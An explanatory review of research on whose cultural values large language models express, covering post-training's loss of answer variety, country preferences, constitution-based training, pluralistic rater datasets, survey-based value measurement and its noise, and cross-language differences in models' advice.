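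Recruiting different raters would help. With equal numbers from both groups, A would win 55% of comparisons and the model would give it 73% of the time. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) found that the choice of raters also affects real models. Models fine-tuned on liberal raters' feedback scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those fine-tuned on conservatives' feedback, and models fine-tuned on White raters' feedback scored 0.046 higher than those fine-tuned on Black raters' feedback. The pattern held across seven model architectures. Training on emotional awareness did not noticeably change toxicity, the other trait tested, so a group's influence seems to be confined to what its members rate. The experiment did not compare raters by nationality.

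### The stage at which variety disappears

Ryan and colleagues made an early attempt to follow these changes through post-training, using nine versions of models from 2023. In one test, a model read a transcript of a word game and guessed the secret word. Base models did about equally well whether the players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. After post-training, the gap between dialects was as large as 17.1 percentage points. Accuracy rose for every dialect, but most for American English, and most of the gap appeared during fine-tuning on example answers. For one Mistral model, that step raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian.

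Ryan and colleagues found that post-training moved models' answers to survey questions towards US opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Llama 2, for instance, went from 2.5 points closer to Nigerians than to Americans to 3.5 points closer to Americans. Its position relative to Germans and Australians hardly changed. Because the researchers used finished models, they could not tell which part of the training caused the shift.

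Karouzos and colleagues had much better material because AI2 published Olmo 3 at every stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety. The last stage was reinforcement learning, mostly with rewards for things a program can check, such as whether a sum is right.

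| Version | Example answers | Preference pairs (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The largest loss of variety came before any preference training, so pooled preferences explain only part of the narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep early loss to its having only two teacher models. Instruct's examples came from more sources, and its early loss was smaller. However, Instruct started from the already narrowed Think model, which weakens the comparison. Versions that AI2 trained by reinforcement learning alone kept 93% of the base model's variety.

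Some of the lost variety was worthless, because a model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied. In story writing, another model judged the post-trained versions better than the base model more than 97% of the time. But the loss was especially large on questions about values and controversies, which often have no single right answer. Many of these questions came from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), and Think lost 78% of its variety on that dataset's prompts. Think's stories used more varied wording than the base model's but were much more alike in meaning. A similar change in essays or lesson plans would be hard to notice when reading one answer at a time.

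### Which countries models choose

A narrower range of answers could still be spread fairly across the world. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, tested this with 1,320 questions on topics from food to politics, translated into 24 languages for a total of 31,680. A typical question was about the values that shape family life in a place the model had to choose. The team put every question to eight models and used another model to identify the countries in their responses. All eight models sometimes gave no usable answer.

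Models most often chose a country where the language of the question is official. They did so for 43% of questions with Command R, which also failed to answer more often than any other model, and for 78% with GPT-4o mini, the highest share. By language, the share ranged from 31% in English to 83% in Assamese. Mor-Lan and colleagues found many US answers in languages other than English. This apparent conflict may arise because their questions did not mention a place, whereas an instruction to choose one may lead the model to use the language as a clue.

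Beyond these home countries, the models repeatedly mentioned the same few others. Japan received 13,261 mentions and the United States 9,518, followed by India, China and France. In English, the eight models received 10,560 prompts in total and mentioned Japan 2,893 times. The overall totals overstate Japan's lead because they exclude US mentions in English, where the US counts as a home country. In the 22 languages where neither Japan nor the US counted as a home country, Japan received 10,368 mentions and the US 8,782, and each led in 11 languages. The results show a concentration on the two countries more clearly than the special attachment to Japan in the paper's title.

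People also favour some answers over others. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) compared how people and models picked a successful country to write about. Of the people, 47% chose an Asian country, 21% a North American one and 8% an African one. The models chose Asian countries 57% to 100% of the time, and only one model ever chose an African country. When asked which language a Spanish speaker should learn next, 56% of people suggested English but no model ever did, so a model's default can leave out even the most common human answer.

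Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight base models with their post-trained versions, in English only, to find out where the concentration on a few countries begins. They scored how evenly each model's mentions were spread across countries, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell in seven of the eight pairs, for example from 0.78 to 0.66 in Llama 3.1 8B. Most post-trained models named more countries in total (Llama went from 109 to 174), but they mentioned a few countries far more often.

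In all four tested versions of AI2's OLMo, the score fell when the model learned from example answers. In OLMo 2 32B, it dropped from 0.77 to 0.65, then rose to 0.71 in later training. The base models had to complete a sentence rather than answer a question, which may account for some of the difference. The team did not search the example answers for Japanese topics, so the reason for Japan's popularity remains unknown.

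Pretraining probably contributes too, since the base models already mentioned the US and Japan often. Across the 24 languages, answers named more countries when the language had a larger share of Common Crawl (rank correlation 0.84). Pretraining seems to make models more likely to mention some countries, and training on example answers then seems to strengthen this tendency.

### Whether a written constitution carries a culture

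Written principles avoid the pooling of ratings, but they can still reflect the culture of the people who write them. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, 55 World Values Survey questions chosen because countries disagree most on them. Claude's answers correlated best with the national averages of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand, and worst with those of Pakistan and Libya (0.28). The US ranked 14th. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's answers fell outside the range of averages for all 90 countries. For example, it rated how justifiable homosexuality is at 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02.

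Individual people can also fall outside the range of all 90 national averages. Anyone who answers 10 does, because a national average can reach 10 only if everyone in the country answers 10. The greater difference between Claude and a population is that Claude's answers hardly vary. It gave the same answer all five times on 40 of the 47 questions. Pourdavood also rewrote the questions as requests for advice and added a sentence saying which of 12 countries the user was writing from. Naming the country made no significant difference to the values in Claude's advice for any of the 12.

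Pourdavood suggests that the constitution pushes Claude to the ends of the survey scale. If a principle requires a model to choose the least discriminatory response, the most tolerant answer always satisfies it best. This is plausible, but the study didn't compare Claude with a version trained without a constitution or with another company's model. A smaller Claude model gave nearly the same answers (a correlation of 0.96), but the two models presumably share much of their training. Without the instruction to answer as in a survey, Claude refused more questions, but the answers it gave barely changed, which suggests that the values come from some kind of training. Pourdavood accepts that pretraining or human feedback could also have produced them.

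### Ways to keep more of the disagreement

Changing a constitution and training again is a better test of its influence. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, did this with principles from the public. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online deliberation platform, to propose and vote on statements about how an AI should behave. The researchers selected statements by their votes, rewrote them as principles and fine-tuned a model on them. According to Pourdavood, this model showed less bias on several measures than one trained on the company's own principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* rates its performance as equal or better, but notes that the process amounts to majority rule. Although the principles came from the public, the vote still pooled people's views, and all the voters lived in one country. *C3AI* (2025) adds that researchers had not yet checked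 how closely such models follow each principle.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts. A third of them lived in the US, and all had to read English. They agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the same answers according to the company's Model Spec. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals and rejected or postponed others. It did not ask participants whether the final wording reflected their views. The ranking model had also learned from human preferences, so the 80% agreement is not an independent check on the rules.

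The same participants also wrote down what they wanted from each answer. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published these criteria in *CoVal* as a full list for each prompt and a core list of up to four popular, compatible criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list included requests to give Islamic context and to leave out religious commentary. The core list included neither, and Hitzig and colleagues say core lists often reflect the dominant views among the participants. Scores based on either type of list matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of comparisons, but predicted an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time.

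Another approach is to recruit raters from more countries. Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk to 21 models and rate the answers. They set quotas to balance world regions and recorded each rater's background so other researchers could study groups separately. All the raters spoke English, and the sample still leaned towards White, Western and educated people.

Raters can express a preference for a value only if the answers they see differ on that value. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but raters can't show this if every candidate answer is secular. The team surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India and found a wide spread of values in every country. Almost all the English answers from 21 models favoured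 secular reasoning and self-expression, and the answers covered only 41% of people's preferences. When four candidate answers were drawn independently, as is usual, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time.

When Zhang and colleagues asked a single model for four answers "that represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional answer rose sharply, to 60%. They then used PRISM's prompts to train models to favour particular values. Models trained on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, did little better than chance against the untuned ones, while those trained on the more varied answers won about 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn these preferences, but not whether people would like the outcome.

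Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where raters disagree. None of the five countries is in Africa, East Asia or the Middle East.

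Developers could also learn a separate reward for each group instead of pooling. In the essay example, a model that knew the user's group would give A to almost everyone in the larger group and B to almost everyone in the smaller one. That suits most people, but it fails the fifth of the smaller group who prefer A, and the developer has to know or guess each user's group. If the group is unknown, the developer could train one model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worse. That model would give A half the time, so people in both groups would get the answer they prefer 50% of the time, compared with 90% for the larger group and 20% for the smaller under the pooled reward. The average over everyone would fall from 76% to 50%.

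*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a method that requires no retraining. For a given country and question, a model generates several demographic groups, produces a range of opinions for each, and combines them. The researchers tried weighting the groups normally, equally and inversely, and a developer would have to choose which weighting to use. Because the opinions are the model's guesses about each group, they can omit the same views that its training text and raters left out.

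## Measuring a model's values with opinion surveys

Researchers who want to know whose values a model expresses usually give it a questionnaire that people in many countries have already answered. This costs little and lets them compare the model's answers with those of each population. But sociologists wrote the questions for people, who have a nationality, some level of happiness and opinions that stay roughly the same from day to day.

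### From ten answers to a point on a map

The best-known version of the method uses the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which is based on World Values Survey data. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which prioritize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which give more weight to tolerance, gender equality, taking part in politics and quality of life. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, obedience to authority and traditional family norms, to secular-rational values, which give these less weight.

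The answers to ten questions determine a position on the map. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) assigns five of the questions mainly to the horizontal axis: happiness, trust in people, signing petitions, homosexuality and national priorities. It assigns the other five to the vertical axis: God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and what children should learn at home.

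Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, set out the procedure that later studies have copied:

1. They took 393,536 people's answers to the ten questions, from surveys in 112 countries between 2005 and 2022. They put the questions on a common scale by subtracting the average answer and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread.
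2. They ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the answers that capture as much of the difference between respondents as possible. The first two sums, after a rotation that makes them easier to interpret, are the map's axes.
3. They rescaled the sums with the survey organisation's formulas, x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01, and averaged them for each country. Missing answers left 107 countries.
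4. They put the same questions to a model, after the instruction "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question". They tried ten wordings of this, including "typical person" and "world citizen".
5. They converted the model's answers using the averages, standard deviations and weights from the human data, and took the mean position across the ten wordings.
6. They measured the straight-line distance from that position to each country and read off the nearest ones.

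Suppose people's average answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable were 4 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 3. A model that answered 10 would score (10 − 4)/3 = 2 on that question. That score would be multiplied by weights derived from people's answers and added to both sums, so the model would not affect the shape of the map.

The map simplifies people's answers. Its two axes capture 39% of the variation, so two models at the same point may still disagree on several questions. Each country's position can also be an average of surveys taken many years apart. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) followed 40 countries over about two decades and judged that only four had changed little. However, *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) notes that researchers have found similar axes at different times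 and in independent studies, so the axes are not specific to one dataset.

### The early results

Several studies from 2023 found that language models' answers resemble those of some groups more than others. As Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) recount in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Santurkar and colleagues found in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that models' opinions leaned towards those of left-leaning, educated and wealthy people. Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from World Values Survey and Pew questions, and found that gaps between models and populations persisted even when they told a model which country to answer for. In *Which Humans?*, Atari and colleagues gave models psychological tests. The models' answers were outliers compared with those of the world's populations, and were closest to those of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich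 and democratic) populations.

Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and farthest from Jordan, at 4.10. All five models leaned towards self-expression to a similar degree but varied on the vertical axis. The researchers had asked the models to answer as an average human being, whose answers differ from a typical Finn's. The model may have its own leaning or a wrong idea of the average person, and this method cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

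When Tao and colleagues named a country in the prompt, the average distance between GPT-4o's survey answers and that country's fell from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance fell to 0.36 for Jordan but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland. For 29% of countries, naming the country did not improve the match or made it worse.

### How much of a model's position is noise

Nguyen and Ahmad tested whether a model's position on the map is as precise as it looks. They repeated the procedure with 12 models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine small open models. Four of the open models were Chinese, and one was the Arabic model AceGPT. They compared the models with the 88 countries that had complete data.

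They asked each of the ten questions, in English, under 30 different instructions, which combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent. The neutral tone copied Tao and colleagues. The friendly one invited the model to share its honest thoughts, and the one they called combative told it to answer directly and decisively. They also repeated one neutral instruction ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that start off a model's random choices. From these answers they computed a noise-to-signal ratio for each model m and question q:

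NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

σ_seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers when only the seed changes, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation of its answers across the 30 instructions. σ_culture is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers to the question.

Phi3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, gave varying answers when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable. Their standard deviation was 1.40 across seeds and 1.51 across instructions, while σ_culture was 2.16. The ratio is therefore (1.40 + 1.51)/2.16 ≈ 1.35. When the ratio is above 1, a single answer is not enough to reliably distinguish the model from the group average.

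Twelve models and ten questions make 120 pairs. Three pairs have no ratio because of refusals. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the other 117 (42%), and the highest was 5.56, for AceGPT on abortion. Larger models were not always steadier. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini's did so on only two. Claude's ratios are probably too low, because Anthropic offers no way to set a seed and Nguyen and Ahmad had to enter its σ_seed as zero. Even so, on the homosexuality question, 25 of the 29 other instructions produced a different answer from Claude than the first instruction did.

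Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, about as far as some countries are from each other, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. These distances are not comparable with those on Tao's map, because Nguyen and Ahmad derived their axes from country averages instead of individual answers. Two models had no position on the map because Llama3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every instruction, and AceGPT refused the one on national pride. The other ten all landed on the self-expression side under the neutral tone, wherever their developers were based.

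The measurements can be this noisy while the lean is so consistent largely because σ_culture, despite its name, measures the spread between models rather than between human cultures. If 12 models all answered 9 or 10 on homosexuality, whatever the instruction, the spread between them would be tiny and the ratio could be large, but the models would still clearly express more tolerance than most populations do. The ratio also depends on which models are compared, since adding one unusual model to the group would raise σ_culture and make all the others look more reliable.

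A high ratio is therefore a good reason to distrust a claim that one model's answers are closer to Swedish answers than another's, but it gives little reason to doubt that models as a group differ from most of the world. Testing that would require dividing by the spread between countries instead.

The ratio also describes a single answer, whereas a position on the map is an average of many. If Phi3-Mini's answers varied independently, averaging over ten seeds and 30 instructions would reduce its noise to 1.40/√10 + 1.51/√30 ≈ 0.72, and the ratio to 0.33. But averaging cannot remove a consistent shift in one direction. The combative tone moved the models 0.51 units towards the secular end on average, so a researcher who used only that tone would get a consistent but misleading result.

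### Questions written for people

A model may answer a survey question consistently without that answer measuring a value. Nguyen and Ahmad use psychologists' distinction between reliability, which is getting the same result each time, and validity, which is measuring what the test is supposed to measure. Their ratio tests only reliability.

Some of the ten questions make little sense for a model, which has no nationality to be proud of and has never signed a petition. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that some questions in the World Values Survey concern respondents' experience much more than their values. The happiness question is the clearest example among the ten. A chatbot that says it is very happy moves towards the self-expression end of the map without expressing any view about society. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) left out questions about happiness and health for a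 similar reason when they chose 101 items from the survey for *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*.

The wording and layout of a question affect models' answers more than they should. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT tended to refuse the survey's original question about how important God is. With the substitute wording, this question was the least reliable of the ten, with the highest median ratio (1.45). When they restored the original wording, its ratio fell to 0.95 and abortion became the least reliable question. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral choices changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" rather than "Case 1" and "Case 2", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

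Refusals are a more difficult problem because they are not random. Homosexuality, abortion and national pride are among the subjects that best separate countries on the map, but developers may train a model not to take sides on them. A model that declines such questions may be behaving as its developer intended, but it drops out of the comparison, leaving only the models that are more willing to answer.

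A model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use. People's answers to values surveys correlate with some of their real behaviour, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of models, which may produce their answers quite differently.

### Whether the lean belongs to the questionnaire

Besides warning about noise, Nguyen and Ahmad argue that if training text caused the lean, models trained for other cultures should move towards those cultures. AceGPT has no position on the map, and the three Qwen models, which were trained on a great deal of Chinese text, are all on the self-expression side. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore think the lean reflects the test more than the training data, since the test has only ten questions, is in English, and reduces everything to two axes.

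The AceGPT evidence is weak, because a model's refusal to answer a question doesn't show that Arabic training failed to change its values. For illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad replaced the missing answer with a neutral value, which put AceGPT at about (0.5, 1.5), near East Asian and Eastern European countries but no Arab country. They count this against the training-data explanation. But the ten models they could place all scored at least 0.88 on the self-expression axis, so a score of 0.5 would make AceGPT the least Western of the group on that axis. The figure may not mean much, though, since AceGPT also answered the question about God under only four of the 30 instructions. A better test would compare AceGPT with the same model before its Arabic training.

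Results for Jais, another Arabic model, give their doubts some support. Wedgwood and colleagues measured how much closer a model's answers came to those of real respondents when the prompt mentioned the country, compared with its answers in English with no country mentioned. When asked in Arabic how someone from Egypt, Jordan or Morocco would answer, four large general models improved by 0.036 to 0.121, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1, while Jais got worse by 0.022. However, Jais is far smaller than at least some of the others, and a model whose English answers were already close to those of Arab respondents would have less room to improve.

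Three other findings count against the idea that the questionnaire alone produces the lean. People's answers to these questions vary widely, and so can a model's. With the same ten questions, still in English, GPT-4o came within 0.36 of Jordan once Tao and colleagues named the country. Since the questionnaire lets a model land almost anywhere, its position when no country is named still needs explaining. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) questioned a model in several languages and still found the closest match with WEIRD countries, so English prompts cannot be the whole cause. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, found a similar lean in open-ended advice, where the models had no answer options to choose from.

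None of this proves that training text is responsible. Tao and colleagues were more cautious about this than Nguyen and Ahmad suggest, and listed English prompts and the values of an American development team as possible causes alongside the training corpus. Better evidence for the role of training comes from experiments that change what the model learns while keeping the question fixed, as Czolgowski and Iyasele did when they shifted a Polish model's answers about God. The instrument probably explains much of a model's exact position on the map and many of the differences between models, but not why nearly all of them fall on the same side.

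### Estimating what other people value

Expressing a value and estimating someone else's are different tasks. A chatbot could correctly report that 40 of the 100 teachers in the student's district want the thesis last, and still move hers to the top. A survey of the teachers would show whether the estimate was right, but a value that a model expresses has no correct answer of that sort, though it can be closer to one group's than to another's. Tao's instructions make the two tasks hard to separate, because a model told that it is an average person born in Thailand has to guess what such a person thinks.

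Wedgwood and colleagues separated the tasks by asking the same questions in four ways, across 13 combinations of country and language. The first version used the local language and named no country. Of the other three, one had the user say where they were from, one told the model to answer as if it came from the country, and one asked how someone from there would answer. The table shows how much closer each version brought the models' answers to those of real respondents.

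| Model | Language only | User's country | Role play | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Three of the four models did best when the prompt explicitly asked for an estimate. They evidently have information about other populations that they do not use when a user only mentions a country. It is unclear whether they should use it, because a person who says "I am from Egypt" has not asked what most Egyptians think. The gains were also modest. GPT-5.4's gap fell from 0.343 to 0.270, though part of the remaining gap is unavoidable because a single answer cannot match a divided population. The models improved most on religion and did worst on trust in institutions and on democracy, where a broad stereotype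 of a country helps less.

In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*PNAS*, 2026), Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues asked several older OpenAI models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would rate statements about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (fair reward for merit), loyalty, authority and purity. They compared the estimates with ratings from 90,802 people. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries such as the United States and Canada, and underestimated those of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

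The underestimates remained when the team repeated the test in local languages with 4,666 new participants in nine countries, and again when it used a different theory of morality and data from 63 countries. The main sample came from the internet, so it may over-represent educated and well-connected people, as Dolan notes. People in some countries may also choose high numbers more readily, in which case a model could rank their values correctly and still guess too low on every one.

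The results show that a researcher who uses a model in place of Nigerian respondents would probably conclude that Nigerians care less about morality than they do. Nobody asked for the models' own views, so the results do not show that the models hold Western morals themselves.

Newer models do much better on the World Values Survey. Daryani and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash what share of a population would choose each answer. On their own version of the map, the average country lies 0.40 from the centre. When the prompt described only "a population of adults", the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 away from the countries, so guessing the centre of the map would have been more accurate. When the prompt named the country, the distance fell to between 0.15 and 0.24. Three of the four models still placed countries too far towards self-expression,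 by 0.04 to 0.12, but Gemini did not.

The improvement may not extend to the moral questions in the *PNAS* study. The World Values Survey and its map are famous, and the models may have learned some of the results from their training text. Their estimates were also out of date. On average, they best matched surveys 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, and stating the year did not help. The five countries they placed least accurately included Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Most of these have plenty of text online, so plenty of text in a language does not guarantee that models will represent its speakers accurately.

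## The social norms in models' advice, by language and country

People ask chatbots what to do about an unhappy marriage, but rarely ask them to rate divorce on a ten-point scale. The advice can favour family duty or personal choice without mentioning either. Researchers have studied such advice by writing dilemmas of this kind and by analysing real conversations.

### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

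In an April 2026 audit, Jeripity Venkata gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" In one, a woman who married six months ago does not want to leave her job, but her husband and both families expect her to. In another, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad while ageing parents struggle at home. Others concern an arranged marriage, therapy that the family considers shameful, and a manager's bad decision.

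For the United States, the models received each dilemma once, in English, with no country named. For each of the other nine countries, they received three versions: one in the local language, one in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and one in English with that sentence. This produced 840 answers in nine languages. Google Translate supplied the translations.

Two other models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting the family or group first) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged their scores and subtracted a figure for the country's values, taken from the World Values Survey and converted to the same scale. A positive difference means the advice was more individualist than the survey figure. The table shows averages calculated from the published scores, rounded to one decimal place.

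| Country | Advice | Survey | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.9 | 2.1 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 4.0 | 2.8 | +1.2 |
| China | 3.7 | 2.5 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 4.1 | 3.2 | +0.9 |
| India | 3.0 | 2.2 | +0.8 |
| Germany | 4.2 | 3.5 | +0.7 |
| United States | 4.2 | 3.6 | +0.6 |
| South Korea | 3.9 | 3.3 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 3.7 | 3.5 | +0.2 |
| Japan | 3.7 | 4.1 | −0.4 |

The gap averaged +0.76 over all answers. GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89) had nearly the same gap, and Gemini's was about half as large (+0.46). Jeripity Venkata names Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps, but Russia, China and Brazil all have larger gaps than India. Indian users received the least individualist advice, so the models adjust to some countries.

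The American figure is the most surprising because, by this measure, the models' advice is more individualist than Americans are, by almost as much as the average gap of +0.76. The advice may be more individualist than any population the models learned from, or the two scales may not match. In either case, the average gap does not mean that the models give everyone American advice.

The lean was strongest on marriage and gender. The gap was +1.85 for the woman's career, about +1.8 for the arranged marriage and +1.44 for the unhappy marriage. It was close to zero for a clash between a religious event and a career opportunity, and it reversed for the manager's bad decision (−0.26), where all three models tended to advise caution and deference. Jeripity Venkata suggests that they learned this from management forums and human resources guides, where the usual advice to employees is to work within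 the hierarchy. Each topic was tested with a single dilemma, so another story about a manager might give a different result.

The wording of the dilemmas may account for part of the lean towards individualist advice. In nearly all of them, the person asking wants something that the family or a superior opposes. A chatbot that sides with whoever is talking to it would score as individualist without favouring individualism in general. In the dilemma about therapy, a doctor has recommended it and the person writes "I feel I genuinely need help", so advice to go would be ordinary medical advice in most places. Rewriting the same dilemmas from the parents' or the husband's point of view would show how much of the lean comes from taking the user's side.

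### Problems with the survey figures

The gaps depend on survey figures that have serious problems. The audit matches each dilemma to a numbered question in the 2017–2022 wave of the World Values Survey, but only Q6, on the importance of religion, fits its label. In that wave's questionnaire, Q75, which the audit lists for gender roles, is about confidence in universities. Q45, listed for divorce, is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. Q71, listed for authority, is about confidence in the government, and Q31, listed for obedience, is about whether men make better business executives. If the audit used the questions with these numbers, its figure for Indian views on married women's careers measures Indians' confidence in universities.

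These problems matter most for Japan, the only country where the advice was less individualist than the survey figure. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the models having learned an outdated stereotype of a hierarchical, group-minded Japan, while surveys show a secular society that accepts divorce. But Japan's survey figure is 5.00, the top of the scale, for four of the ten dilemmas, so the gap on those four could not be positive. Real national averages almost never reach the end of a scale, so the audit probably stretched the figures to give the highest-scoring country a 5. Japan still had a gap (−0.48) without the marriage and gender dilemmas, but that calculation included two of the four figures of 5.00.

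A comparison that doesn't rely on survey data gives better evidence of a stereotype. When the prompt was already in Japanese, adding "I am from Japan" lowered the average score from 3.90 to 3.63. The equivalent sentence raised the German score slightly, from 4.10 to 4.15. The models therefore seem to treat being Japanese as a reason for more group-minded advice. The audit's survey figures are too weak to show whether that idea of Japanese people is out of date.

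The scores for the advice itself are more trustworthy than the gaps, but they also depend on models' judgments. The two judges agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.58), and they knew each user's country, so they may have scored the same advice differently for a Nigerian and a German. Results can also vary widely with the choice of judge. In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge whether GPT-4o's answers to 100 everyday questions in English favoured any culture. One judge found no cultural bias in 10% of the answers, and another found none in 99%.

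### Claude's values in 20 languages

Researchers who study real conversations don't have to decide how to word a dilemma. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's values across models and languages*, which covers 309,815 conversations from its Claude.ai service. In each one, a user asked Claude to do a subjective task, such as advising them about a job or a conflict with a friend. The sample has roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the service's 20 most common languages.

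The researchers started with 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's responses, and grouped them by hand into 339. Claude then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation. A statistical procedure looked for values that tend to occur together and arranged them along four axes:

- Deference (accommodating what the user wants) or caution (guarding against risk and harm).
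- Warmth (encouragement and positive framing) or rigour (accuracy and precision).
- Depth (nuance and explanation) or brevity (doing only what the user asked).
- Candour (honesty about uncertainty) or execution (a polished, confident result).

Claude's average position on an axis could reflect its users as much as its own behavior. If Hindi speakers asked for comfort more often than Russian speakers, Claude would seem warmer in Hindi even if it treated everyone alike. Anthropic therefore controlled for each conversation's task, its topic, and the values the user expressed.

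Differences between languages remained, and were largest on the warmth and candour axes. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it used polite language and humour and praised people's ideas and work. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It was also most deferential in Arabic, where it leaned towards brevity, and most cautious in English, where it leaned towards depth. It leaned towards candour in Dutch, for example by admitting its own errors, and towards execution in Indonesian. In Anthropic's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different ideas of how good it is.

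The four axes capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed, so two conversations can score the same on all four and still differ in most ways. The differences between models were also small compared with those between conversations. Opus 4.7, the most cautious of the three, averaged 0.24 standard deviations from the overall mean on the caution axis. Small average differences can matter when millions of people use a system, but they are little help in predicting what a particular Hindi speaker will read.

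The labels are another source of doubt because Claude wrote the answers and also labelled the values in them, as well as the users' values, tasks and topics for the controls. If Claude recognises a courteous Hindi phrase as warmth but overlooks its English equivalent, the study would record a difference in labelling as a difference in behaviour. The three models' profiles matched their reputations (users had complained that Opus 4.7 hedges a lot), which suggests that the labels capture something real. But this only checks comparisons between models, and native speakers would need to label a sample to check comparisons between languages.

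Anthropic does not know what in its training data causes the differences. It suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, and that some languages' data may contain more professional writing, which expresses different values. It also does not yet know how much of the variation is desirable. Claude's warmth in Arabic might suit Arabic conversational conventions, or it might mean that Arabic speakers get less of the criticism that Anthropic wants Claude to offer. The study has no human baseline, such as how Arabic speakers advise each other, so it shows that Claude's defaults vary but not whether they reflect the norms of any group of people.

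### English and Chinese prompts

In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Lu, Song and Zhang tested whether the language of a prompt affects more than the tone of the answer. They gave GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE 3.5 the same psychological tests in English and Chinese, 100 times in each language. Some tests measured whether the answers treated a person as independent or as connected to others. In one, the model picked a pair of circles to represent someone's relationship with family or colleagues, and the circles overlapped more when the prompt was in Chinese.

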